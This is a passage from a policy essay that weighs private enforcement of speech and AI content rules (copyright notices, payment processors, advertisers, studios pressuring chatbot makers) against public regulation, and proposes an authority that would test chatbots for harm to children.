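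Private companies can suppress speech without help from officials. The law professors Jessica Silbey and Eric Goldman argued in *Copyright's Memory Hole* (2019) that people use copyright to make unwelcome information disappear, although its purpose is to encourage authors to create and publish. The Miami property owner Raanan Katz bought the copyright in an unflattering photograph of himself and sued a blogger who had used it in posts criticising him. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the blogger's use was fair, but a less determined critic might have deleted the picture after the first demand letter.

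Output filters make such mistakes harder to challenge. When a platform removes a post after a copyright notice, the user can object and may get the post back. But if a filter refuses a request for a cartoon mocking Disney, the user has no post to restore and often doesn't know which company's complaint led to the filter.

Payment firms and advertisers owe most people no explanation. The Digital Services Act offers a partial model, because it requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's income and requires larger ones to handle complaints. A demonetised video maker in France therefore has a formal way to challenge YouTube. These rules do not cover a card processor that drops an image site, or an advertising agency that takes a newspaper off its list. A law could require processors to give reasons and some notice before they cut off a lawful business, with an exception for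 urgent abuse. But forcing advertisers to justify every place they choose not to advertise would interfere with their freedom of speech.

### The case for private enforcement

Despite these dangers, private enforcers sometimes achieve things that governments cannot, and they are often much faster. Disney's letter to Character.AI worked within days, while the European Commission's investigation of Grok was still open eleven months after the images spread. A regulator has to gather evidence and hear the company's side to reach a fair decision, which does not protect children who use a dangerous chatbot in the meantime.

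Companies also know their own subject. Music publishers can tell immediately whether Claude has printed one of their songs, and they have a strong reason to keep checking. A regulator would need to hire people or buy software to do the same. Companies can also exert pressure across borders more easily than most laws can. Denmark's bill would apply only in Denmark, but Hollywood studios obtained promises from a Chinese developer about products it offers in many countries, and the same few payment firms pressured both Civitai and Tensor.Art.

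Governments also face limits that companies do not. The First Amendment prevents American officials from banning most hateful speech, but advertisers may refuse to fund it. Anyone who wants less of that speech online without giving the government power to ban it has a good reason to prefer pressure from advertisers, provided that officials do not choose the advertisers' targets.

Some of the speed of private enforcement comes from public law, though, which weakens the argument from speed. X probably acted quickly on the copyright notices in the 2024 audit because Congress had given copyright owners a procedure with consequences for platforms that ignore it. Congress can give others a similar procedure, preferably with a way to contest false claims.

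For private conversations, a faster complaint procedure is not enough, because often nobody complains. A child may not recognise bad advice, and the chat may not mention any company. A public authority could run tests without waiting for a complaint, as the two advocacy groups did when they tested Character.AI with invented children. It could repeat the tests every few months on all the large chatbot services, including characters that nobody owns. It could also have legal powers that the two groups lacked, to demand internal records and order the developer to correct the model. Such an authority would need clear limits on what it could treat as harmful, and developers would need a right to challenge its orders in court.
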